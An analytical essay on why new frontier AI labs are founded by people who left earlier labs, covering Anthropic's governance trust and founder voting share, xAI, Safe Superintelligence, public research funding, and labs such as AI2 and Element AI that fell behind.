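The economist Steven Klepper found that in industries such as cars and semiconductors, people who had left a leading firm, often after a disagreement over its direction, founded many of the best new companies. These companies did well because their founders brought knowledge of the business with them. AI labs fit this pattern. A researcher who distrusts her employer can leave, and investors may fund her if she already knows how to train a leading model. A mission helps her recruit others who share her complaint. If this explanation is right, people from earlier leading labs should usually be the ones who found new leading labs, and the way those labs are organised should reflect their founders' complaints.

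Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and seven of them founded Anthropic in 2021. The usual account is that they left because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence for that account but also evidence of personal quarrels, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

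Amodei and Brockman disagreed early on about whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei found the idea unacceptable, and Brockman did not. Later they fought over the language models. Amodei had played a large part in GPT-2 and GPT-3 and tried to limit Brockman's influence over that work. He also felt that colleagues denied him recognition, for example by leaving him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

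The concern about safety could still have been sincere. People who believe a technology could be catastrophic have good reason to care who controls it, and someone who feels pushed aside may become more willing to see his bosses as reckless. But if the quarrel was partly about who should be in charge, a new lab run by the people who left only partly solved the problem of trusting those in charge.

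### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic took investors' money from the start, so it never had to turn a nonprofit into a business. Its founders registered it in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this was the first step in a legal design meant to commit the company to safety while letting investors profit.

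Directors of such a company may weigh the public's interests against profit, but this permission alone is a weak safeguard. Anthropic points out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so others can do little if directors always put profit first. The Trust is meant to make some directors accountable to people who do not gain when the share price rises.

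The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special kind of share, called Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they could elect grew in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, until it was a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but Anthropic's board picked the first five. The company must also notify the Trust before certain major changes.

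Anthropic included an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in its investment documents in 2021 and gave the Trust shares in 2023. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's board, which made the Trust's appointees a majority of the seven directors.

The Trust also has a deliberate weakness. Because the arrangement was an experiment, Anthropic lets a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the Trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders strongly opposed. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for being able to correct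 mistakes, but it could have kept that ability and still published the size of the majority required.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's filings for its share sale revealed another centre of power, a company belonging to its seven founders. The company would hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that each founder still at Anthropic gets one vote on how to use the share. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other stockholders combined on those matters.

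KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the Trust keeps its right to choose most of the directors and that the founders' votes count in electing the rest. But thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, trustees who dismissed a popular chief executive could be defeated, as OpenAI's directors were in 2023, but their opponents could win by voting, without having to threaten to resign.

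Anthropic's arrangement protects the mission from outside investors better than from its founders. It spreads power among seven people, which is safer than giving it all to one. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so they have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But they have worked together for years and share a stake in Anthropic's success. According to thezvi, they also told investors that the business depends on using AI to improve AI and would lose to competitors if it failed. The trustees do not have that commercial interest, so it matters whether they can win a disagreement with the founders.

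### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk introduced xAI in July 2023. He had left OpenAI's board five years earlier, so he was not a discontented employee, though he hired researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reported Musk's argument that AGI seemed likely to happen anyway, so a person could only be "a spectator or a participant". Musk also said he did not want one company to dominate AI, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

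Musk had used the same argument about domination to help found OpenAI. He registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. The claim about curiosity was new, but an AI that wants to learn the truth about people would not necessarily care whether they are safe, and Musk did not explain in his plan what would make it care.

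Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI. They promised to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything, so that commercial pressure would not interfere with safety. Sutskever had voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive six months before he left the company that May. When he left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, but his new company seemed designed to avoid what OpenAI had become. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion in its first year, despite having no product. Google's parent company and Nvidia both invested, and the lab trained its models on Google's chips.

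| Lab | What worried the founders | Their remedy | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google might control AGI alone | A nonprofit that would share the benefits | At first, the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI was not careful enough, by the usual account | A company that studies safety on its own leading models | The founders and the Trust |
| xAI, 2023 | One company might dominate, with an AI that did not seek the truth | A competitor with a "truth-seeking" AI | Musk |
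| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Selling products interferes with safety | No products until the AI is safe | Its founders and investors |

The founders of all four labs blamed the danger partly on who was building AI or on those builders' incentives, and all proposed to build it themselves. Only Anthropic gave outsiders the power to choose most of its directors. Each new lab also had to compete for the same researchers and chips, and could become the next lab that someone else had reason to distrust.

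The pattern fits Klepper's findings well, though DeepSeek's founder came from finance rather than a leading AI lab. Distrust also can't explain which new labs succeed, because the founders who got furthest were those who could persuade someone to pay for computing power.

### Public money and regulation

Governments might have changed this by building a public alternative. Economists have argued since Richard Nelson's work in 1959 that companies spend too little on basic research, because much of the benefit goes to others. Governments therefore pay for it, mostly through universities, and companies turn the results into products. In AI, companies found that basic research could quickly become profitable. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson give the example of the transformer, an important scientific advance that companies used almost at once.

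American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The corporate total covers every kind of spending on AI, so the gap in research spending was smaller. But Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019, as much as those American agencies together allocated two years later. In Canada, academics' demand for GPUs on the national computing system grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the system could meet only a fifth of it.

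More public money would have helped universities, but it might not have produced a leading lab. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers finished BLOOM, a language model trained on a French public supercomputer. It was about as large as GPT-3 but came out two years later, and it did not match the best company models. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on rented Amazon computers. Falcon was one of the strongest downloadable models of its time, but the institute did not stay close to the leading labs. To lead, a public lab would have needed many billions of dollars every year and enough experienced researchers to use the money.

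Universities might still do valuable work with much less. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted them to have enough computing to check companies' models and build alternatives in areas that offer little profit, but did not ask them to produce a fixed share of research. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that if a few organizations control the best models, the usual harms of monopoly could follow, including less competition in research.

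Weak regulation is a poorer explanation for the small number of leaders. If David Sacks is right that large companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones, earlier regulation might have left even fewer leaders. Competition authorities could have had more effect by blocking the cloud partnerships, but OpenAI and Anthropic would then have needed money from elsewhere, and Google, which already owned its computers, might have gained most. The lack of law made the labs' own promises more important, because for years there was little else to hold them to.

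### Two labs that did not keep up

It is useful to compare OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with labs that had similar advantages but did not stay in the lead. Anyone who studies only these three may conclude that a public mission leads to success.

Paul Allen, the billionaire co-founder of Microsoft, started and funded the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. It had respected researchers and the aim of developing AI "for the common good", and it has remained a nonprofit. In 2024 it released a language model called OLMo together with its training data and code, which the leading labs do not do. But the institute's models have been much smaller than theirs. In 2025 Nvidia and the American government's National Science Foundation announced $152 million of support for the institute's open models, a large sum for a nonprofit but about 3 per cent of the lowest cost Amodei had predicted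 for training one leading model that year.

The institute is the closest match to the lab OpenAI's founders first described. It stayed a nonprofit and published more than OpenAI did, but it could not stay at the frontier. This supports the view of OpenAI's leaders that donations would not have been enough. It also shows that a lab can do useful research for the public without leading, if its founders are willing to accept a smaller role.

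Element AI had more money at first but a different plan. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several entrepreneurs founded it in Montreal in 2016. It raised about $257 million from investors including Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, and talked of spreading AI beyond the American tech giants. It mostly built AI tools for banks, insurers and other businesses, and struggled to turn that work into products it could sell widely. In November 2020 ServiceNow, an American software company, agreed to buy it for a reported $230 million, less than it had raised.

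Element AI had a famous scientist and investment from large technology companies, but its sale suggests that prestige and early money are not enough without a product. Computing costs probably did not end its independence, because it did not train the largest models. OpenAI also lacked a product in 2020, apart from newly opened access to GPT-3, but Microsoft was willing to keep paying for its research.

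Two labs are too few to separate the effects of money, strategy and luck. Both were well known enough to leave a record, but many of the small projects that said they wanted to benefit humanity left little more than a website. Nobody knows how many of those projects would have done well with the billion dollars Microsoft invested.
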